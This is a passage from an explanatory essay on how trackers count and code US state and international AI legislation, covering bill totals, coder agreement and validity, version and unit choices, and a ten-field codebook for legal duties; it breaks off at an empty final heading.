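# Measuring What AI Safety Legislation Requires: Codebooks, Agreement Between Coders, and Language Models as Coders

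## What AI legislation trackers measure and why their counts disagree

An AI legislation tracker is a maintained list of bills, laws and related documents about artificial intelligence, usually with labels that describe what each one does. Legislators, lobbyists, journalists and researchers rely on trackers because few people have time to read the texts themselves. Counts of the AI bills introduced in American state legislatures in 2025 range from a few dozen to 1,200, depending on who counted and how they defined an AI bill.

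The labels come from a method that social scientists call content analysis. A coder, either a person or a language model, reads a text and assigns codes, which are categories such as "requires incident reporting". A codebook defines each code and gives rules and examples for when to apply it. Some coders label whole bills, while others label provisions, the parts of a legal text that each do one thing, such as imposing a duty or defining a term. The difference matters because a long bill can contain dozens of provisions, many of which require nothing of anyone.

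A count of AI laws depends on which stages of the legislative process it includes. In a typical state, a legislator introduces a bill and the chamber's leaders send it to a committee, where many bills die. If the committee approves it, the full chamber votes, and then the second chamber goes through the same steps. Once both chambers have passed the same text, clerks prepare a final "enrolled" copy for the governor, who can sign or veto it. Even a signed law may not take effect for some time. Colorado's legislators passed a broad AI act in 2024, then voted in 2025 to move its start from February to June 2026.

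### The main trackers

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), an association that serves state legislators and their staff, keeps a broad list of AI legislation sorted by topic, from health and elections to housing and criminal use. MultiState, a firm that follows bills for paying clients, keeps another. According to its public tracker page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, MultiState's "AI-related" category includes study committees, budget items, self-driving vehicles and facial recognition because its clients care about different things.

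Two privacy organisations keep narrower lists. The IAPP, a membership body for privacy professionals, lists only bills that apply to private organisations and cut across economic sectors (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*). The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit, lists bills that could directly or indirectly affect private companies building or using AI. It leaves out bills that mention AI only in passing, changes to criminal statutes, and bills on subjects such as elections, housing and public education (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025, *The State of State AI*).

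AGORA, by contrast, is an archive of laws, regulations, standards and other governance documents from the United States and abroad, run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University (Emerging Technology Observatory, *AGORA*). Annotators apply 77 thematic codes to the documents. According to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, AGORA includes only texts that address AI directly and collects state documents ad hoc. It is therefore not a reliable source for counting state bills. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* uses language models to sort more than 1,000 AGORA documents by the risks, sectors and actors they concern, so it has the same gaps.

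The University of Denver's Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data (CAID) downloads state legislative records in bulk, more than 1.4 million bills so far, and searches them with about 128 word patterns, according to its *U.S. State AI Policy Tracker*. Staff file a bill as "core" if AI is its main subject and "adjacent" if AI comes up within another policy area, then compare the results with NCSL's list. CAID's launch announcement, *Tracking AI Policy in the U.S. States*, reports as a benchmark that the system captures all the bills that appear in both sources. That is true by definition, however many bills the system misses. A useful benchmark would give the share of NCSL's bills that the word patterns failed to flag.

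### One legislative year, many totals

The table also includes counts for the 2025 state sessions from a database at Vanderbilt University's AI Law Lab and from the Transparency Coalition (2025), an advocacy group. The Vanderbilt and IAPP figures come from *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), an article for the Consumer Federation of America.

| Tracker | Date of count | Bills | Became law | Figures from |
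|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | end of 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | MultiState |
| MultiState | 21 November | 1,136 | 136 | MultiState |
| Vanderbilt | 11 August | 1,065 | 219 | Winters and Weiland |
| NCSL | October report | 1,033 | – | Gluck and colleagues |
| Denver, core bills only | all of 2025 | 657 | – | Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data |
| Transparency Coalition | late October | nearly 600 | 73 | Transparency Coalition |
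| FPF | October | 210 | 20 (by FPF's definition) | Gluck and colleagues |
| IAPP | July | 56 | 6 | Winters and Weiland |

The four broad counts are close, at between 1,033 and 1,208 bills, though lists with almost the same total can still contain different bills. The counts of laws differ more. Vanderbilt had 219 in August, while MultiState had 136 three months later, from a longer list of bills. Vanderbilt counts bills "active" in 2025, which can include bills left over from an earlier year, and Winters and Weiland describe its database as including everything. That probably explains some of the gap.

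The most quoted figures are MultiState's from November. Its *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) reports 1,136 bills introduced, 136 enacted, and 26 with "specific mandates on private sector AI developers or deployers". It puts the enacted share at 10%, though 136 out of 1,136 is 12%. The count of introductions is also inflated, because legislators in New York and several other states often introduce two companion bills to produce one law. MultiState counted each New York pair once among enacted laws but twice among introductions. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* gives year-end figures of 1,208, 144 and 28.

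What about the 110 laws outside the group of 26? MultiState sorted 65 of them as restrictions on deepfakes and 19 as duties on public bodies alone. The remaining 26 contain no mandates at all. (That this is also 26 is a coincidence.)

Fifteen of the 26 laws with private-sector mandates put narrow duties on "deployers", which MultiState defines as anyone who uses an AI system in their business. California's AB 578 requires food delivery platforms to give customers a way to reach a human being, and Texas's SB 1188 requires health practitioners to check AI-generated information before it goes into a patient's record. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, describes the 26 more narrowly, as laws that "directly regulated AI companies". Some entries are hard to see as company duties at all. New Mexico's HB 178, according to MultiState's summary, directs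 the state nursing board to write rules. Yet Texas's SB 441, which requires AI apps and websites to remove sexual deepfakes within 72 hours of a reasonable request, is among the 110. Only one law on the November list, California's SB 53, deals with how the developers of the most advanced models manage catastrophic risk.

FPF's figures depend just as much on definitions. Gluck and colleagues count a bill as "enacted" once both chambers have passed it and it has been enrolled, even if the governor has yet to act. By that definition, they counted 20 enacted bills in October 2025, of which governors had signed 11. Governor Gavin Newsom of California then vetoed at least two of the other nine, SB 7 on automated decisions in employment and AB 1064 on children's use of chatbots. The trackers also classified New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier models, in different ways. FPF counted it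 as enacted in October, while MultiState listed it as awaiting the governor's decision in November and counted it as a new law in its final tally for the year.

The clearest disagreement is between two FPF counts of bills that impose an obligation on industry. The count is 160 of the 210 bills (76.2%) on FPF's own list, but 295 on NCSL's list, which the supplement by Gluck and colleagues sorts by the same question. FPF left whole subjects off its own list, and some of the bills on those subjects presumably bind companies. The sorting of NCSL's list also leaves 53 of its 1,033 bills unaccounted for, since it shows 295 with obligations and 685 without.

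Other sources give still other numbers for the private sector. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan write that NCSL tracked 589 private-sector AI bills in 2025, counting Washington, D.C. and two territories, and PYMNTS, a financial news site, reported about 450 bills aimed at regulating private use. "Private-sector bill", "bill aimed at private use" and "bill that obliges industry" are evidently different categories, though they sound alike.

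### How "over 1,000 bills" became an argument

The large total became an argument in the debate over federal preemption, the doctrine under which a valid federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 a House committee added a proposed ten-year moratorium on state enforcement of AI rules to a budget bill. That same month, Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, called on Congress to choose between preemption and a moratorium, noting that the country had reached 1,000 AI bills in just over four months, or almost eight a day. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, from the R Street Institute, where Thierer works, also used the figure and noted that it included some federal bills.

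The Senate dropped the moratorium, but the number stayed in use. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Attorney General to challenge state AI laws in court. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), blamed more than 1,000 state bills for "a patchwork of rules, disclosures, and reporting requirements". This was mistaken, because a bill creates no rules unless it becomes law, and about 88% of the bills on MultiState's list had not. In March 2026 the White House adviser David Sacks cited 1,200 bills. Hayden reports this as a figure for 2026, but it is very close to MultiState's total for 2025.

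Critics of the 1,000-bill figure gave smaller numbers. *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000 AI state bills* (2025), by the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, estimated that roughly 40% of the bills were not really about AI, and that about 90% of the rest put no specific requirements on AI developers. That leaves about 60 of the 1,000. Adler would be surprised if more than 40 or so a year mattered for frontier AI development, with most of those failing to pass. Winters and Weiland pointed to the IAPP's 56 bills, of which six had passed, and observed that 1,000 bills is only 0.4% of what state legislators introduce in a year. Hayden reviewed 276 state laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 and found that 33, in 12 states, contained rules specific to developers or deployers.

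These replies are stronger than the original claim, but they have weaknesses too. AI bills' share of all legislation doesn't measure the cost of complying with them. The IAPP's list deliberately omits sector-specific bills, some of which bind AI companies. Hayden counts 33 laws in three years, while MultiState counts 26 for 2025 alone. Combining the two counts would leave only seven laws for 2023 and 2024, so Hayden probably applied a stricter test.

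Frazier and Thierer made a better argument for preemption than the bill total. They worried that even a handful of states with their own versions of the RAISE Act would leave AI companies hiring different auditors to apply different metrics. The number of bills doesn't show whether this would happen, because five laws could cause it and a thousand bills might not. The total they offered as grounds for preemption also includes bills they praised, such as Montana's "right to compute" law, which protects access to computing resources. To test their worry, a researcher would have to find laws that impose duties on the same company and compare what each requires. Adler similarly asked critics of state regulation to show the contradictions directly.

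### Mention, coverage and duty

A tracker's labels can record three different facts about a text. The weakest is that the text mentions a term or subject. One part of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* records whether each document mentions any of ten technical terms. Denver's word patterns also start by detecting mentions. The CAID team checked these patterns against about 650 hand-coded bills and dropped 36 of the patterns, including "data", "bias" and "token", because such words also appear in bills that have nothing to do with AI.

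Coverage is a stronger finding. It means that the text deals with a subject at some length or as a main concern. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Subdomain* rates documents on their coverage of a list of AI risks. Denver's core category is a coverage label, as is the primary focus under which FPF files each bill.

A law creates a duty only where its operative text, the part with legal effect, binds someone to do something or refrain from it. MultiState's count of 26 laws and FPF's count of industry obligations are broad attempts to count duties. People interested in AI safety usually want narrower counts, such as the number of evaluation mandates or incident-reporting duties. An evaluation mandate is a binding duty on a named actor to test or assess an AI model or system. An incident-reporting duty is a binding duty to notify a named recipient after a defined event. FPF's "AI safety" category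 can't be used to count either one, because it combines safety testing, published safety protocols and whistleblower protection.

One provision of Texas's HB 149, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, mentions evaluation without requiring it. According to the IAPP, a company must respond to an inquiry from the state attorney general with documentation covering several topics, including its evaluations of the system. A keyword search for "evaluation" would find this law, and a coder rating coverage might well mark evaluation as one of its themes. But the provision only requires the company to answer the attorney general, so a count of evaluation mandates should leave it out.

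### Consistent codes can still be wrong

The reliability of a set of codes is the degree to which independent coders, or one coder on two occasions, assign the same codes to the same text. Its validity is the degree to which the codes record what the law requires. People often test reliability but assume that the codes are valid.

The IAPP says its tracker "treats voluntary requirements the same as mandatory requirements". Many AI bills offer a safe harbour, which gives a company some protection from liability if it chooses to run a risk-management programme or carry out an impact assessment. HB 149 offers one to companies that find a violation through their own internal review and substantially comply with a recognised risk-management framework, but it doesn't require any company to adopt such a framework. Two careful coders following the IAPP's rule would still always agree that a safe-harbour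 bill like this has a risk-management requirement.

Suppose 100 bills contain a provision on risk-management programmes. The programme is compulsory in 40 of them, and in the other 60 it only earns a safe harbour. If two coders both mark all 100, they agree perfectly, but 60 of each coder's codes are wrong as statements about legal duties, and anyone who quotes the total as a number of mandates reports two and a half times the true number. Marking both kinds of provision may suit the IAPP's readers, who advise companies and want to know which practices a law rewards, but the resulting labels don't show what the law compels.

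Disagreement does bear on validity, because it sets a minimum for the coders' average error rate. Suppose two other coders separate compulsory programmes from voluntary ones and give different answers on ten of the 100 bills. If each bill has one correct answer, one coder must be wrong on each of those ten, so together they have made at least ten errors, an average of at least five each. Agreement doesn't set a maximum error rate, because two coders who share a bad rule make the same mistakes.

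## Choosing the documents, the version and the unit of text

Before coding starts, someone chooses which bills to include, what counts as a single bill, which version of the text to read and how much of it to label at once. Each choice can change a tracker's totals even if no coder makes a mistake.

### Finding the bills

The Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data gets the bills for the Denver tracker from Plural Policy, which collects them from all 50 state legislatures. Software searches each bill's title, and its full text where Plural has it, for the tracker's word patterns. Core patterns name AI or a direct technical equivalent, such as "neural network" or "automated decision system". Adjacent patterns are technical terms like "computer vision" that turn up in bills about other subjects, such as medical diagnosis. The method needs little enough computing to run on every bill in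 the collection. The tracker also records which concepts triggered each match, so an outsider can see why a bill is on the list.

A keyword search can miss relevant laws because legislators choose their own words. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its AI Act with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which regulates "automated decision-making technology" and never uses the phrase "artificial intelligence" in its 24 pages. The terms "machine learning" and "large language models" appear only where the definitions exempt certain spreadsheets. A search for those terms would find one of the country's best-known AI laws only because of that exemption.

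Human screeners for AGORA, the Georgetown archive, decide whether a document "directly and substantively" addresses AI. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, describes their rules. A bill that mentions AI only in passing, or only in its findings (the opening statements about why a law is needed), doesn't qualify. A bill about algorithmic decisions generally does, even if it never uses the phrase "artificial intelligence". Under these rules, screeners would keep SB 26-189 and drop a budget bill that mentions AI once.

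People are slower than pattern matching, though, and two sensible screeners can disagree about what counts as "substantively". AGORA has one person screen each document and two people read each accepted document for tagging. It may be better to move the second reader to the screening stage, because a second tagger can spot a document that doesn't belong but never sees the ones a screener rejected. Screeners also see only the candidates that reach them. AGORA's come partly from saved searches and other organisations' lists, including the IAPP's, and nobody screens a bill that all the sources missed.

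Wrongly included bills are therefore easier to fix than missed ones. They waste coders' time, but coders can remove them, whereas they never see the bills that the search missed. Dropping generic patterns, as the Denver team did, makes sense for a list that goes straight to the public, but it can only add to the number of missed bills. When people will read the results anyway, it is better to search broadly and have them reject the irrelevant bills.

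### Estimating what the search missed

Coders can estimate how many AI bills a search missed by reading a random sample of the bills it rejected. Suppose legislators introduce 130,000 bills in a year, the search flags 1,200 of them, and coders confirm that 1,000 are AI bills. The search's precision, the share of flagged bills that are AI bills, is 83%. To estimate its recall, the share of all AI bills that it found, coders read 2,000 bills drawn at random from the other 128,800 and find four AI bills, a rate of 0.2%. That implies about 258 missed bills and a recall of 1,000 out of 1,258, or 79%.

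An estimate based on only four bills is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the count runs from about 1.1 to 10.2, which corresponds to between 70 and 660 missed bills and a recall between 60% and 93%. Even finding no AI bills in the sample of 2,000 wouldn't prove that the list was complete, because the upper limit on the rate would be roughly 3 in 2,000, or about 190 missed bills.

Coders can make better use of the same reading time by sampling more heavily where they expect more misses. They might read one in ten of the rejected bills that match a discarded pattern such as "bias", and one in 100 of the rest. When they estimate the total number of misses, each miss in the first group counts as ten and each one in the second as 100.

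A second tracker can also help estimate how many bills are missing. If one list has 1,000 AI bills, another has 900 and they share 800, the standard estimate of the true total is 1,000 × 900 ÷ 800, or 1,125. The two lists together contain 1,100, so an estimated 25 bills are missing from both. The true number is probably higher, because the estimate assumes that the lists miss bills independently, and a bill with unusual vocabulary is hard for everyone to find.

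Comparing lists also requires matching their entries. The Denver team matches its bills to NCSL's by state and bill number, after standardizing formats such as "SB 123" and "S123". But Plural Policy's *SB 25B-004* (2025) and *SB 4* (2025) are two records of the same Colorado act, with different numbers. Bill numbers also restart with each session, so a match that ignores the session can attach one NCSL entry to several unrelated bills. Such errors may explain why Denver's launch announcement reports 3,502 "NCSL-confirmed" laws in the dataset, while its methods page describes about 2,600 distinct NCSL bills. The two pages may also date from different months.

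### Deciding what counts as one law

Companion bills, which inflated MultiState's count of introductions, are the simplest case. Counting both bills is reasonable for measuring how busy legislators are, but not for calculating success rates. If 100 proposals are each introduced as two bills and 20 proposals become law through one of them, the success rate is 10% of bills but 20% of proposals. A tracker can keep both records and give them a shared proposal number, so that users can count either way.

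Carry-over bills raise the same problem across years. According to MultiState, 44 states entered the second year of a two-year session in 2026. Unfinished bills from 2025 carried over in 23 of them, while in the other 21, sponsors who wanted to try again had to reintroduce their bills. The same stalled proposal therefore becomes one bill in some states and two in others, and a tracker that counts every bill "active" in a year also counts each carried-over bill twice, once per year. Counting bills in the year of introduction and linking reintroduced bills to their predecessors avoids most of this double counting. The links also matter for testing language models, because a model can do well partly by having seen a bill before. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a dataset of 1,260 AI policies and found six recurring titles, such as reintroduced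 bills, in both the training data and the test data.

Omnibus laws cause the opposite problem, because one law contains many. The National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes every year, is mostly not about AI, but recent versions have AI provisions scattered through them. AGORA calls such laws "packages" and splits them into separate documents, one for each distinct AI topic. This makes the provisions easy to find and tag, but one act of Congress can add a dozen entries to the archive while a state's broad AI law adds one, so AGORA's document totals are not totals of laws. A field naming the parent act would let users group the entries by law.

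General laws that apply to AI without naming it are the hardest to handle. The Emerging Technology Observatory leaves out the Civil Rights Act of 1964, for example, but would include a later regulation applying that act to discriminatory AI. It excludes older general laws because the set that might bear on AI has no clear limit, and lawyers can dispute whether any one of them applies. The rule is sensible, but readers may assume that something is legal because the tracker lists no law against it. Colorado's 2026 act drops the 2024 act's duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, but provides that developers and deployers may still be liable under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws, which an AI tracker would normally exclude. A tracker that showed only the AI acts would make it look as if Colorado had stopped prohibiting algorithmic discrimination.

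### Which version of the text

Colorado's AI Act has gone through several versions, which show how much the coding depends on which one is used. The table is based on the legislature's texts and summaries.

| Text | Duties on general-purpose models | Impact assessments | Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Duties start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 24-205, introduced April 2024 | yes | yes | yes | July 1, 2025 |
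| SB 24-205, signed May 2024 | no | yes | yes | February 1, 2026 |
| SB 25B-004, introduced August 2025 | no | no | no | February 1, 2026 |
| SB 25B-004, signed August 2025 | no | yes, restated | yes, restated | June 30, 2026 |
| SB 26-189, signed May 2026 | no | no | no | January 1, 2027 |

As introduced in April, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required developers of general-purpose models to adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. It would also have required developers to mark synthetic content so that machines could detect it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024) then replaced "everything below the enacting clause" with new text under the same bill number. The legislature's summary of the enacted law, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), includes neither set of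 duties. A tracker that coded the April text and later changed only the status to "enacted" would record rules for general-purpose models that Colorado never passed.

The introduced text is still the right one for studying what legislators propose, and every bill has one. But counting legal duties requires at least the signed text.

Coding from summaries is even riskier. A bill in the August 2025 special session was meant to replace the 2024 act, but legislators amended it so that it only postponed the act. The late version of *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) includes all the amendments but still has the original summary on its front pages, where the bill "eliminates" the 2024 provisions. Anyone coding from that summary would record the repeal nine months early. The title is also misleading, since it describes the bill as a measure "to increase transparency for algorithmic systems". Digital Policy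 Alert's *Act concerning measures to increase transparency for Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025), an entry in a tracker of digital regulation, classifies the Senate's vote on the bill as a "user/subject right", although the entry's description mentions a delay. A second Digital Policy Alert entry classifies the same vote as "data protection regulation".

Coding from the full text can still lead to double counting. The signed *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) changes the dates in the earlier act by reprinting the sentences that contain them, including the requirement to complete an impact assessment. A coder working section by section would correctly find an impact-assessment duty, so the tracker would list two for Colorado, one from each act, when companies faced only one. An amending act needs a code for what it changes, which here is a date.

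Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of Colorado's 2024 act on April 27, 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) concludes that the 2024 act "will not take effect". The statute itself is less clear. Its fifth section gives nearly the whole act, apparently including the repeal, a start date of January 1, 2027, but the old duties were due to begin on June 30, 2026. On a literal reading, the old text remained law for the six months in between. A coder shouldn't try to settle that question, but the record should show both dates and refer users to a lawyer's view.

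The new duties are still due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, confirms that the attorney general's October draft rules keep that date and that final rules will follow shortly before it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by xAI could delay the start. The replacement law requires documentation, notices to consumers, record-keeping and a chance of human review. It does not require impact assessments, and developers and deployers do not have to tell the attorney general when they discover discrimination. A tracker that coded the 2024 act and was never updated would list two incident-reporting duties that the new law does not contain.

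Stale records are hard to spot because a repeal usually has a different bill number from the law it repeals. AI Law Tracker's *Know Your AI Compliance Status*, a compliance site, still listed SB 24-205 as "Enacted" in July 2026, two months after the law was replaced, with an updated date of January 1, 2027.

Official data fields can also be misleading. The legislature's page for the new act, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), gives an effective date of May 14, 2026, although only a few provisions, mainly about rulemaking and funding, took effect then. AGORA's status field can't show that the other provisions take effect later, because "Enacted" covers both documents that are in effect and documents that will be. A usable record needs the version coded, its retrieval date, the date each duty becomes binding, and links to any later acts that change the law.

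### Whole bill, section or duty

Suppose a legislature passes the following invented bill, and three trackers count its evaluation mandates and incident-reporting duties.

| Section | Content | Evaluation mandates | Incident-reporting duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Title | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Findings, which praise safety testing | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Definitions | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Developers must test a model before release, retest it after major changes and have an outside auditor assess it each year | 3 | 0 |
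| 5 | Developers must report serious incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and to customers within ten days | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | Employers must test hiring software for bias and tell its developer if it fails | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | Developers must keep test records for five years | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | Safe harbour for companies that adopt a testing standard | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | State agencies must assess their own AI systems each year | 1 | 0 |
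| 10 | Whistleblower protection | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | Penalties | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | Start date | 0 | 0 |

The three trackers record different counts for the same bill, all of them correct, because each codes a different unit of text. The tracker that codes whole bills records one evaluation mandate and one incident-reporting duty. The tracker that codes sections records three evaluation mandates and two incident-reporting duties, and the one that codes individual duties records five and three.

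Whole-bill coding is quick and shows how many states have any evaluation mandate, but it would give the same single mark to a bill that only made one agency review its chatbot. Section counts are less precise than they look, because they depend on how drafters divide the text. If they merged sections 4 and 6, the evaluation count would fall from three to two, though the law would be the same. Duty counts wouldn't change with that kind of redrafting, but they take more work, and coders have to agree on where one duty ends. Someone could fairly treat testing before release and retesting after changes as one duty with two triggers, for a total of four. It is best to code duties and add them up, since a tracker can turn duty codes into section or bill counts but can't do the reverse.

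AGORA began with whole documents and now divides most of them into segments, often a section or subsection each. Annotators tag each segment "standing alone", ignoring cross-references and the definitions of its terms. Every tag therefore rests on words in front of the annotator, and annotators can't disagree about how far to follow a reference. This approach works well for finding passages about a topic.

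Coding each section separately works badly for legal duties, because drafters spread them across sections. Suppose section 4 of the invented bill said only that a developer must "complete the protocol" before release, and section 3 defined the protocol as adversarial testing. A coder would not find an evaluation mandate in either section alone, because section 4 doesn't mention testing and section 3 only defines a term.

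In Colorado's 2026 act, the meaning of some sections depends on text elsewhere in the act. One section gives consumers a chance of "meaningful human review", but the definitions contain the requirement that a trained reviewer must not simply default to the system's output. The section on notices to consumers appears to bind every deployer, but four sections later the act exempts many organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, from that section except in decisions about employment. An annotator who read only the notice section would not know about this exemption. AGORA does take definitions and cross-references into account for a separate label that marks segments as unrelated to AI. An annotator can therefore use definitions to recognise that a segment concerns AI, but must ignore them when choosing its tags.

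A tracker of duties can keep small units and still avoid this if its coders see each section together with the definitions it uses, the sections it cites and any exemptions from it. They should attach the code to the section that imposes the duty. In the Colorado example, the notice duty would stay with the notice section, and its record would list the health-care exemption.

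## Writing a codebook for legal duties

Once a coder has found a duty and the definitions and exemptions that affect it, they record what it requires. To apply a single label such as "requires incident reporting", the coder has to decide that the text imposes a duty, that the duty concerns incidents, that it falls on someone in particular and that it is legally binding. If two coders disagree about the label, nobody can tell which of these judgements they disagree about. It is better to split the label into questions that coders answer one at a time.

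### Coding by question

Researchers in public health law have worked this way for well over a decade and call it policy surveillance. Temple University's Center for Public Health Law Research publishes many of the datasets. Researchers pick a topic, such as state laws on naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. They read enough laws to see how the laws vary, then write a list of questions with fixed answers, such as whether a prescriber is immune from criminal prosecution for prescribing naloxone to a layperson. Coders answer from the text of the statute, cite the section behind each answer and record when the answer started and stopped being true. A second researcher codes some or all of the laws independently, and the team publishes the questions and coding rules with the data.

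The questions are narrow because epidemiologists use the answers to test whether a law changed the number of overdose deaths. A label like "addresses naloxone" is useless for that test, since state laws differ mainly in whom they protect and from what.

AI trackers can borrow the policy surveillance method with two changes. Policy surveillance datasets usually have one row per state for each period, which shows whether a state has a rule but not how many duties it imposes, so a tracker that counts duties needs a row for each one. AI statutes also share less standard wording than laws on an older topic. Coders should therefore copy the law's text next to the standard answer.

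### Ten fields for one duty

The table lists ten fields with their allowed values. The last column shows the values for one duty in the invented bill, the developer's duty to report serious incidents to the attorney general. For this example, suppose that the bill is now law, that section 11 sets a fine and that section 12 delays the start by a year.

| Field | Allowed values | Example |
|---|---|---|
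| Who must act | developer; deployer; distributor; public body; other | developer |
| Wording | must; must not; must not unless; should; may | must |
| Action | test or assess; report; disclose to users; keep records; other | report |
| Object | model; system; use; organisation | model |
| Trigger or threshold | before release; after a change; at intervals; after an event; on request; always (with any number copied exactly) | after an event |
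| Deadline | fixed period; open wording such as "promptly"; left to later rules; none stated | fixed period: 72 hours |
| Recipient | regulator; affected people; another company; public; none | regulator |
| Exemptions | by size; by sector; by use; by compliance with another law; none found | none found |
| Penalty | fine; order to correct; loss of a licence or legal protection; none stated; expressly none | fine |
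| Legal force | binding law, guidance or proposal; and in force, not yet in force or ended | binding law, not yet in force |

Every field also needs the values "unclear" and "not applicable". A blank should mean only that nobody has coded the field yet.

The fields help coders decide where one duty ends and the next begins. If coders open a new record whenever the actor, action, object, trigger or recipient changes, they count five evaluation mandates and three incident-reporting duties in the invented bill. Testing before release and retesting after major changes become two records because the triggers differ.

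Coders can make mistakes even in recording who must act. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) codes rules on general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks) in the European Union and 19 other places that host no leading developer. It lists Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act as one of only two binding evaluation duties that reach the company that built the model, but its abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a duty. The confusion may come from the Korean act's term "AI business operators", which covers both developers and deployers. If the record gave the law's own term and every standard role it covers, a reader could check this.

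The Emerging Technology Observatory's documentation for AGORA, the Georgetown archive, has a simpler problem. It describes a column named "Primarily applies to the public sector" as true if the document applies mainly to the private sector or civil society. The name is presumably a mistake, but anyone who filters by it will get the wrong documents. The column is also false both for documents that bind only the government and for documents that bind everyone. A list of actors would distinguish the two. It should include only those who must comply, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative codes separately from those who propose, enforce or monitor a rule. Otherwise every bill that the attorney general enforces will seem to impose duties on the attorney general.

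The wording field needs the value "must not unless" because drafters often write a duty as a ban. Arnold and colleagues quote a provision that makes it unlawful for employers to use an automated hiring tool that has not had a bias audit in the past year. This ban in effect requires an audit of any such tool an employer wants to use.

Values within a field shouldn't overlap. Schwab and colleagues use one field for the type of obligation, with "must", "should", "may" and "report" as alternatives. But "report" is an action, and a text can say that someone must report or should report. The study has 27 provisions on incident reporting but only nine marked "report" in this field, so coders gave at least 18 of them some other value. For the nine marked "report", this field doesn't show whether reporting is required or recommended.

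The object of a duty is often unclear because legislators use "model" and "system" loosely. A model is what training produces, and a system is the product built around it. Of the 52 legal definitions of general-purpose AI that Schwab and colleagues collected, half describe a model and only four describe a system in the sense of the EU's AI Act. Another eight use the word "system" but list properties of a model. Coders should mark ambiguous texts "unclear" instead of guessing, since the answer can decide whether a duty falls on the company that trained the model or the one that built an app with it.

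For a threshold on training computation, coders should record the number and whether crossing it is sufficient, necessary or only creates a presumption. Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to carry systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, but the developer can rebut the presumption. Korea's threshold is 10^26, and a model must also meet two other conditions. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations is therefore presumptively covered in the EU but may not be covered in Korea.

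Deadlines with open wording should also have their own value, because they are weaker than a 72-hour limit but stronger than no mention of time. Only six of the 27 reporting provisions set a period in hours or days. A regulator can still find that a company delayed unduly, so Schwab and colleagues go too far when they argue that nobody can breach a reporting duty unless the text sets a period for it. They also report that the EU backs its "without undue delay" duty for the riskiest models with fines.

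The penalty codes "none stated" and "expressly none" also mean different things. Nineteen of the 27 provisions state no consequence for failing to report. The Indian government's AI guidelines, however, deliberately separate reporting to a planned national incident database from punishment, to encourage people to report. Coding both as "no penalty" would make India's policy choice look like an oversight.

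### Why legal force needs its own field

Schwab and colleagues found 382 provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Of these, 85 (22%) are in binding law, and the rest are in guidance, strategies and bills that have not passed. A tracker that recorded only wording would count 185 provisions (48%) as mandatory: 94 requirements, 27 standing mandates for public institutions and 64 prohibitions. Most of the 94 requirements are outside binding law. For example, bills in Kenya, Chile, Brazil and Nigeria would require companies to assess risks, but none has passed.

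The 22% doesn't measure how strictly governments regulate AI. Its denominator includes guidance and strategy documents, so a government that publishes a long guide lowers the percentage without repealing any rules. The sample also leaves out the United States and China, and the study normally counts sections rather than individual duties.

Coders also need a rule for what counts as binding. The study classifies a Brazilian resolution on AI in the courts as hard law in its text but as soft law in its reference list. The National Council of Justice, which issued the resolution, governs the courts, so the resolution can bind judges and court staff without binding the public. If all ten of the study's provisions on judicial oversight come from this resolution, reclassifying it as soft law would cut the binding share from 22% to just under 20%. A codebook could settle this by counting a rule as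 binding if it binds the actor named in the first field.

Some guidance puts pressure on companies to comply even though it isn't legally binding. According to an expert reviewer, a bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignored the central bank's AI guidance would risk its licence, and a Japanese interviewee said that companies there treat ministry guidance as an order. Coders can't see this pressure in the text, so they should record the guidance's legal form and note any pressure to comply separately, with its source. That way, a count of laws doesn't depend on guesses about behaviour.

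The recorded date matters as well. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *EU AI Act* entry in AGORA gives 13 March 2024 as the date of enactment, which is when the European Parliament approved the text. The act came into force that August, and its duties began to apply in stages from February 2025. A researcher who used the March date to study the act's effects would start looking almost a year before any company had to comply.

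### What a code entry contains

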